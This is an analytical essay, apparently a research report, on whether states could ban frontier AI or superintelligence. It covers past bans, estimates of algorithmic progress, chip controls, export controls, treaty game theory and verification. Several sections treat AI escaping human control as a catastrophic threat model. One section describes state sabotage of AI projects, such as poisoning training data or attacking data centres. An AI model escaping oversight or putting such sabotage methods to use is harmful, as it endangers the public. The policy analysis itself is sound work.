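The five cases are too few, and too unlike one another, to prove what makes a ban work. They do fall into a pattern:

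| | Demand | Substitutes | Can outsiders see the product? | Who could do it | Shared revulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Very strong | Few | Rarely | Almost anyone | No | Drinking fell, then partly recovered |
| Strong encryption | Strong | Poor | Rarely | Any good programmer | No | Spread after some delay |
| Biological weapons | Weak for most states | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely, until someone uses them | States and a few skilled groups | Yes | Most states complied, but one cheated on a huge scale |
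| Cloned or edited babies | Weak | Embryo screening | Yes, if anyone announces it | Specialised laboratories and clinics | Yes | No confirmed clones, and three edited children |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Strong | Mining abroad | Through electricity use | Anyone with machines and cheap power | No | Fell sharply, then partly recovered |
| Frontier AI | Very strong | Existing and specialised models | Partly | Few companies and states, for now | Not yet | |

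The two most successful bans were on things that people had little demand for and widely found repugnant. Since both conditions were present each time, we can't tell from these cases whether either would be enough alone. Easy access to inputs did not determine which bans succeeded, since a skilled microbiologist can find anthrax more easily than a cryptocurrency miner can find cheap electricity.

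Strong demand makes frontier AI harder to ban. Philpot reports that publicly traded Bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and are converting their sites to this work because it pays better than mining. But customers are paying for useful systems, and may not want one that its own makers cannot control. A ban limited to superintelligence would meet less resistance than a ban on AI, provided people believed that the danger began with systems more capable than the products they already use.

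Existing models and specialised systems for medicine or engineering could substitute for the AI that a ban would prevent. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. He likes the idea of steering development rather than simply stopping it, but suspects that people would lose more than the proposal's supporters hope. Embryo screening gives most couples what they would have wanted from gene editing, but a government that fears a rival's superintelligence is unlikely to accept a good medical model as a substitute.

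AI development is only sometimes visible. A company that sells a model has to reveal it, as He Jiankui eventually had to reveal the gene-edited twins, but a company or an army could use a powerful model privately for years. As long as training takes a vast number of chips, it is easier to notice than the resulting model.

The small number of capable developers would help enforcers of an AI ban more than any other feature of the technology. Prohibition agents faced millions of potential distillers, whereas only a handful of organisations can now train a frontier model. No other ban in the table began with so few potential violators. The ban on biological weapons comes closest, and its worst violator was a superpower, the Soviet Union.

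AI development mostly does not provoke revulsion. Many AI researchers say that the technology might kill everyone, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for ways to slow it down. Yet working at a leading laboratory still brings prestige and a high salary, whereas He Jiankui lost his career within weeks of announcing that he had edited the genes of human embryos. Attitudes can shift quickly after a disaster, but a ban meant to prevent the first disaster must be in place before it happens.

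Maas identifies other conditions that encouraged a single country or company to hold back: a long road to an uncertain payoff, nothing profitable to sell along the way, and one institution in charge of the project. AI development meets few of these conditions. Each new model earns money that helps pay for the next, and several companies are competing to build AI.

### Slowing an activity and stopping it

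Most of these bans slowed an activity for a while, which may be all that a government wants. With superintelligence, however, a single violation could be fatal. If a ban fails the first time someone breaks it, Prohibition failed at once, and the encryption controls failed in 1991, when PGP went abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention had already failed when it came into force in 1975, because the Soviet programme was running. The ban on edited babies failed six years after CRISPR was published. Only the ban on cloning people is still intact, nearly 30 years after Dolly, and hardly anyone has had a good reason to break it.

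Carlsmith expects an AI ban to work better within a country than between countries. He argues that when a government outlaws something and seriously tries to enforce the law, it usually deters a great many people. Governments already forbid some kinds of weapons research, though he admits that illegal AI would be more tempting. Between rival countries, he thinks a large group of states could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. But he doubts that a pause could last for decades, because secret research on better algorithms is so hard to detect.

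A pause of a few years would be very useful to someone who wants time for safety research, and Carlsmith thinks the first years would be the most valuable. The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose would need to hold for much longer, against far more demand than the ban on cloning has faced.

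## How long will powerful AI need scarce chips?

Chip controls can hold back dangerous AI only while training it takes a large number of chips. Matching an existing model takes less compute every year, and therefore fewer chips, because researchers find better methods and better data. But developers use several times more compute each year to build models that surpass the existing ones.

### How fast training gets cheaper

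The compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor *g*. Published estimates of *g* range from under 2 to about 60.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a comparison of estimates, still takes its figure for language models from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They examined pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, in 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7, close to the threefold trend that the draft treaty assumes. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a *g* between 1.8 and 6.3.

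The price of getting a given result from AI has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and people sometimes quote these much larger numbers. But they don't measure how much easier training has become, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper and when developers train a small model for longer so that it costs less to run.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast, found a much lower rate. Researchers trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the two changes gave a *g* of only 1.57. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same web pages,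 and filtering a fixed supply of text can bring only limited gains. The experiment left out data that companies buy from experts or generate with other models.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he guesses that *g* is about 10 once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He thinks the evidence is poor, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. His 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One critic argues that this assumption could have led the study to overstate the rate of progress by a factor of up to nine.

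Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem of short-lived benchmarks by combining 38 of them into a single scale for 179 models. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models had been trained in the same way at different sizes. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so *g* = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. However, the three families separately gave values of *g* from about 4 to about 20, and allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

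The highest estimate comes from MIRI, the institute that published the draft treaty. For each level of capability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was 16× per year, and an average using weights the researcher chose by judgement was 60×.

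Several well-known estimates cluster around 3 or 4, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that they measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the highest estimates may also treat the use of someone else's compute as algorithmic progress. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, although it could not have existed without the large one.

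### Whether the gains depend on large scale

Ho finds his own estimate puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain much of the difference. Some methods may also help much more in large training runs than in small ones, in which case efficiency would have risen partly because developers had more chips.

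Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the design most language models used before transformers. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

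They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better way of dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

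If most gains depend on scale, limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute *T* times algorithm quality *A*, but only while *A* is smaller than *T*. If compute stops growing, capability rises no further than *T*^2, however much algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a similar dependence, measuring capability by the length of tasks AI can complete. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length. Researchers with few chips might also miss a valuable method, since some methods look useless until someone tries them in a large training run.

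Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that for a fixed training budget of 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every eight. That makes *g* about 1.9, and nearly all the gain comes from the switch to transformers. Without another change that large, progress on small runs would be much slower.

This is encouraging for supporters of chip controls, but the experiments were tiny. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to runs more than 10,000 times larger. They also stopped at 2023, so they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that this advance alone was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 without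 much growth in training compute. If governments restricted compute for years, researchers might put more effort into methods that suit small runs, as academics with few chips already do.

The draft treaty's unmonitored allowance of 16 H100s is also large compared with these experiments. In a year, those chips can perform about 15 times as many operations as the 2023 benchmark that Gundlach and colleagues use, and about 20,000 times as many as the largest run in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment. Their owners could therefore benefit from many of the methods that help only at larger scale.

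### A year on sixteen chips

The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is a fifth of the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Once methods are five times as efficient, a year's work on those chips will achieve what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fivefold gain will take log 5 / log *g* years, or just under 18 months if *g* is 3.

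The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for two larger targets. The first is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column assumes that superintelligence needs the equivalent of 1,000 times that compute. Nobody knows the real figure, so that column shows only how sensitive the answer is to *g*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Until 16 chips match today's 10^24 FLOP | Until they match 5 × 10^26 | Until they match 5 × 10^29 |
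|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Research halted | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.57-fold | Dwarkesh Podcast | 3.5 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought | 2.5 years | 12 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.5 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 11 months | 4.4 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 8 months | 3.4 years | 6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 5 months | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |

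The first target matters least, even though the treaty's limit refers to it. Anyone can already download models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so an owner of 16 chips would gain little by training another. A cluster that size becomes dangerous when it can produce a better model than the ones people already have.

The fastest rates are also the least convincing in the last column. Distillation may help a small developer catch up with a stronger model, but one trying to go beyond the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. If a ban prevented anyone from building a stronger model, progress beyond today's best models would probably be slower than the rates researchers have measured for catching up.

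Halting research would make the biggest difference. If research stopped, 16 chips using today's methods would need about 2,500 years to match the Grok 4 run. But a complete halt is unlikely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* offers a guess that a ban would cut research to 1% to 10% of present effort. If that is right and progress slowed in proportion, the fivefold gain in the first column would take about 15 to 150 years.

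Stealing better methods could shorten the time until a group can build powerful AI without scarce chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by as much as 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. In the extreme case, replacing the worst methods with the best would reduce a group's compute needs by as much as nearly four years of progress at a threefold yearly rate.

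A state with a larger hidden cluster would need much less progress. On Koopmanschap and Barten's count of China's chips, the 1.5% that Plan A's planners expect to miss would be about 17,000. With threefold progress each year, those chips could match the Grok 4 run after nine months and reach the imagined 5 × 10^29 after seven years. Reaching 5 × 10^29 would take 12 years if *g* were 1.9. On ChinaTalk's higher count of 2.8 million, there would be about 42,000 missing chips, which could match the Grok 4 run in a year with today's methods. Plan A's planners expect that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would require slow progress, a more distant target or both. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains very uncertain.

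### The frontier needs more chips each year

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the trend continued until 2030, the most compute-intensive models would be trained with about 3,000 times as much compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report puts algorithmic progress at two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

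Compute has remained essential for building the best models and seems to account for most of the progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* compares a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that all developers share, or about 12 doublings against three. But the compute required for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold, through shared methods, individual companies' techniques and better designs for particular models.

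CNAS, a Washington think tank, described much the same split in 2024. It thought rising costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability could fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

A ban that stops training runs from growing removes only one source of progress. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would then take about 2.6 years. If governments froze compute but research continued at the same pace, it would take 6.3 years. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, a freeze would extend the wait only from 1.8 years to three. Controls on compute alone therefore cause a shorter delay when algorithms improve quickly, which is also when governments would most want a delay.

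If the gains depend on scale, freezing compute would also slow research and lengthen the delay. This is the main reason the dispute over *g* matters so much for a ban. A rate that researchers measured while compute was growing may not continue once that growth stops.

Even without a ban, the largest training runs are unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It also reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. If the largest runs grow fivefold while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, the share of that capacity each run uses almost doubles every year. The runs must eventually grow more slowly, which would make it easier for smaller developers to stay close.

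### Scattered machines and ordinary computers

A developer who cannot put thousands of chips in one building might try to train a model across many sites. The most prominent example is Covenant 72B, described in *ImportAI 449* (2026). About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12), or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model was comparable to a good one from 2023 or 2024. In July 2026, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gave the same 0.1% figure for the largest successful run of this kind.

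Decentralized training runs are growing fast. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that their compute grew 20-fold each year after 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks slow internet connections are a manageable obstacle, though they waste some compute. Spreading training from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the training compute, and training across 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

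Finding enough chips would be harder. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is 20 times the draft treaty's limit but only 4% of the Grok 4 training run. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin mining, about $30 billion, might manage 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI thinks scattered projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

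These comparisons describe projects that recruit in public. A secret project could not advertise for thousands of volunteers, and a legal ban would discourage most of them. But a secret project might not need to match the frontier. Covenant 72B used less than half of the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit, and if training efficiency triples each year, the same amount of compute would achieve what 10^24 FLOP does today within nine months. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by allowing fewer chips in each.

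Ordinary computers are much less useful for training. Plan A's planners think training one frontier model today would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If progress cut that requirement threefold each year, a model of the same capability would take about 0.06% to 0.12% after four years, which is still millions of devices if the world has ten billion. Training the next frontier model would take many more.

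However, consumer devices can run an increasing range of models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) covers more than 5,000 language models and finds that the size needed for a competitive benchmark score shrank more than tenfold in a year. If somebody releases a dangerous model, smaller versions that need no scarce chips could therefore soon follow, although this does not let anyone train a new frontier model on a laptop.

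### What export controls have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which provides some evidence of how controls work in practice. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that China has about 14% of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Smugglers brought in some of them, and Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records that an enforcer could later use to find them.

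Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, have partly replaced the missing imports, but Chinese developers still have far fewer chips than the leading American developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which the controls long allowed. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business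 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If they are right, scarce chips still largely determine how fast one of China's leading developers can work. It is too early to tell whether the rule will slow Moonshot's releases this much.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones despite having fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026, up from about three months in an October 2025 estimate.

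These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and suggests that the public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies over time because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, a leading company pulls ahead when it finds a new approach, and others catch up by working out what it did.

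Distillation helps them do that. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, part of the followers' progress depends on American companies continuing to train stronger models with very large numbers of chips.

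The record of export controls is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if nobody were allowed to build the next frontier model. Followers could still catch up with the best existing models, probably within months, and might improve on them through their own research. But they could no longer learn from a stronger competitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

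Export controls also have a different aim from a ban. The United States wants to keep a lead, so a Chinese model that arrives seven months late can count as a partial success. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop the model from being built at all. But export controls face resistance that a shared ban might not. American officials have to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them, and they cannot inspect its data centres. If both powers enforced a ban, Chinese police would look for hidden chips in China, and chip factories everywhere would have to account for their output.

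The controls show how a government behaves when it thinks others are trying to deny it computing power. China has bought foreign chips while it could and invested in making its own. Barnett expects that governments that see a ban coming might likewise stockpile chips, so a long public negotiation could leave more chips hidden by the time it ended.

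## Would rival states bind themselves?

Even if inspectors could find every large cluster of chips, the United States and China would still have to let them look. Each government can keep building towards superintelligence or hold back. Its choice depends mainly on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is and what it expects its rival to do.

### The same choice at two levels of risk

Some invented values illustrate the choice. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 0 to each state. Building superintelligence first is worth 10, letting the rival build it first is worth −10, and an expensive tie is worth −2 to both. If anyone's system escapes human control, both states lose 100. The table gives the average result for one state, and the same figures apply to its rival with the roles swapped.

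| | If it thinks disaster is 2% likely | If it thinks disaster is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | 7.8 | −12 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −11.8 | −28 |
| Both build | −4.0 | −21.6 |

At 2%, each state does better by building, no matter what the other does. So both build and end up with −4, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* describes the race between the two countries in the same terms. Cooperation on safeguards would be rational, but neither government wants to slow down first.

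At 20%, a state does best to hold back if its rival does, so once both have stopped, neither has a reason to start again. A race is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build gets −21.6 by joining in and −28 by staying out. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the outcome depends on whether the players trust each other. With these values, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is building is above about 65%. Verification is especially useful here, because each government can use it to confirm that the other isn't racing.

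The table assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project had an independent 20% chance of disaster, a race would raise the total risk to 36% and each state's result would fall to −37.3. A state would then do better to stay out, even if its rival was certain to build.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the two states sign a ban. As before, cheating pays when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, where *G* is the gain from a hidden project, *p* the chance that others find and stop it in time, and *L* the penalty if they do. The gain depends on how dangerous the state thinks superintelligence is. If *W* is the value of building it first, *D* the loss in a disaster and *q* the believed chance of disaster, then

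*G* = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

The next table keeps *W* at 10 and *D* at 100, and gives the lowest chance of detection that would deter a cheat.

| Believed chance of disaster | Gain from an undetected project | Detection needed if the penalty is 5 | Detection needed if the penalty is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 2% | 7.8 | 61% | 28% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 47% | 18% |
| 8% | 1.2 | 19% | 6% |
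| 10% | −1 | None | None |

Persuading a government that the risk is 8% instead of 2% deters it more than quadrupling the penalty does. But the result depends heavily on how much the government values the prize. If it values lasting dominance at 50 and believes the risk is 5%, inspectors would need a 68% chance of catching it to deter cheating, even with the heavier penalty. It would remain interested in cheating until it put the risk at about 33%.

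In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

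A government also cannot tell which row of the table describes its rival. Leaders who privately think the risk is 10% may talk as though it were zero to improve their bargaining position, while others who see no risk may raise safety concerns to slow the other side down.

### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

No court can make a superpower obey a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties would survive without outside enforcement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, when full cooperation would bring large gains, a self-enforcing treaty usually has only a few members. If a country leaves, the remaining members can punish it only by polluting more, which also hurts them, so the punishment is likely to be mild.

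In ordinary arms control, each side can threaten to resume building if the other cheats. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone cannot credibly threaten to build it, so it would need to enforce a ban with some other punishment, such as trade sanctions or an attack on the cheating state's data centres.

Barrett's later work offers a more hopeful example in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave more countries a reason to join. The countries that supply chipmaking equipment could similarly restrict trade in it with countries outside an AI agreement. It also helps that such an agreement could start with two states, because neither could leave the work to many others, as a small country can with climate change.

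Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes agreement harder. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave groups of ten volunteers money that they could contribute to prevent a shared loss. Most groups contributed enough when they knew the amount required, but nearly all fell short when they knew only that it lay within a range. Similarly, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI system. A limit would be easier to keep if both governments believed that crossing it would be disastrous than if each suspected it was too cautious.

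### What inspectors would learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Two rivals should both want a deal, they say, because arming against each other often leaves them no safer and much poorer. But inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, and what they see may also help the other side win a war. A deal is possible only if a state can safely allow enough access to expose cheating. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government feared that inspectors would gather information its enemies could use to attack it.

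Inspections pose a greater security risk for software than for conventional weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that counting the explosives in a store does not make them less effective, whereas a cyberweapon is nearly useless once its target has seen how it works. An inspector who reads an AI company's code might learn which flaws its models have found in foreign computer systems. Any chip treaty would also require a list of data centres, which a rival could use to choose targets.

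Designs for an AI ban differ greatly in how much they would reveal. Whole-lab inspection gives a rival's staff access to messages and code, while an inspector enforcing a hardwired pause mostly needs to know what the chip factories are making. Emery-Xu and colleagues would favour the simpler kind of rule, because they expect violations to be detected sooner under a ban on a whole class of easily identified activity than under a rule meant to separate acceptable computing from unacceptable.

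Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site's code and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model. The host state would have to believe that the system was not being used to spy, and the inspecting state would have to believe that the host had not tampered with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that to convince both sides, the designers must let both study the system closely, which also makes it easier to sabotage.

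While private companies lead AI research, governments may be somewhat more willing to accept monitoring by a neutral body, since it would watch their companies rather than their armies. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that companies will keep this lead, and think it would be naive to design a treaty on the assumption that states will leave AI development to business.

### What major powers have given up

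Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for a precedent among arms-control treaties since the middle of the nineteenth century. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They discuss three apparent exceptions:

- *Biological weapons* were of limited use to most armies, as their history shows. British analysts at the time thought germs would add a negligible amount to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb.
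- *Nuclear weapons in space*, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids, were something the superpowers had largely lost interest in. Space is also easy to watch, and the treaty restricts deployment, which is easier to detect and reverse than development.
- *Missile defences*, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited in 1972, would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance. When they began to look workable, the United States withdrew.

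The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closest to a counterexample. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the main measure of naval power, and scrapped some they already had. But the navies kept most of their strength and put more effort into cruisers and other ships, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. Both could still reach the same targets with missiles launched from aircraft, from submarines or from further away. Between 1990 and 1996 the Soviet Union, the United States and China each stopped nuclear test explosions, which did restrict development. By then they had results from many earlier tests and increasingly good computer simulations.

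The finding holds in these cases, though partly because "ready substitute" can be read broadly. Almost any weapon that a state has given up had some alternative, so a strict enough reader could dismiss every example on that ground. The record still suggests that great powers seldom give up an advantage they cannot get another way.

A government's willingness to give up superintelligence would depend on whether it expects to control it. If it does, it will see superintelligence as the most powerful weapon ever made, and history suggests that it will not give it up. A government that expects to lose control would not see a usable weapon at all. Biological weapons were unattractive partly because they endangered their own users, and an uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous. A ban might also be easier to accept because militaries could keep using controllable AI below the forbidden level.

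Emery-Xu and colleagues think great powers prefer non-proliferation, which stops other countries from getting a technology while the powers keep it. The tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did, so a failure does less harm and members of the agreement have less reason to cheat. The United States and China might therefore find it easier to agree to keep frontier AI from everyone else than to stop their own work. That would reduce the number of countries able to build superintelligence, but the United States and China would still be racing each other.

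They also list what a major power would want to know before it accepted limits on itself: how soon it would discover cheating, how long a cheater would then need to finish its project, whether anyone could stop the project in that time, whether the agreement's collapse would leave the power worse off than before, and how everyone would get from the present situation to the new one. They worry that a cap could hold many competitors just below the dangerous level, where each would be tempted to rush past it. They think such limits are easiest to agree on before anyone has pulled far ahead, because a leader has more to give up.

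### Koonin's case from self-interest

Koonin expects states to sign agreements and then abandon them when the costs become visible. His example is climate policy, where governments have repeatedly promised larger emissions cuts than they have made. The costs of cutting emissions fall on identifiable groups now, while the benefits come later and go to everyone, including countries that did nothing. He thinks an AI treaty would fare worse. A country that cheats on emissions mainly saves money, whereas one that cheats on AI could gain better intelligence, weapons and logistics, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war.

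He adds that the burden would be uneven, because outsiders can see whether an open society with independent courts is complying, but an authoritarian state can hide its research. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue more bluntly that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because a country that is behind gains when everyone else slows down. The second reason would also give China an interest in a real slowdown. If a follower wants the leader to stop, it may accept inspections that it would otherwise refuse.

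Koonin also argues that few voters feel a loss when their country forgoes nuclear weapons, but a ban on AI development might deprive them of better cancer diagnosis, new drugs, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. He expects doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers to oppose a ban, and doubts that any government could resist them for long. He acknowledges that many Americans are angry about AI, but says they mostly object to how people use it and to its energy needs.

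How far this argument applies depends on how broad the ban is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, would prevent companies from training many useful models. A ban that took effect only near superintelligence would allow today's products and much further medical research. But it would still give up the chance that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases that nothing else could.

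Self-interest could also favour a ban. The If Anyone Builds It website argues that governments would want to join one if they understood the danger, because they would fear for their own lives. A government gains no advantage from a machine that kills its own population. Even North Korea, which broke international rules to build nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. The site suggests that people who expect cheating are imagining a technology with a 95% chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It accepts that some state might take that gamble, but argues that the true odds are much worse.

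In the table above, cheating is attractive at a 5% risk but not at 10%, so the site's argument works if leaders come to believe the risk is high. But they would have to rely on a forecast. Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after everyone had seen what happened at Hiroshima, whereas the first proof that superintelligence is uncontrollable might be a catastrophe that nobody survives. Disagreement among experts also gives a leader who wants to continue developing AI a respectable reason to do so.

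### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because rival states could not verify each other's compliance. They propose deterrence instead. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished, fearing either that the state would lose control of the system or that it would keep control and dominate them.

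They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could begin by spying on a company's internal messages. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Building underground to avoid such attacks might take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

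Hendrycks and colleagues say that the great powers are already in this position and that it requires no lengthy negotiations. To maintain it, however, governments would have to make clear what they would attack and how, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to grant that access.

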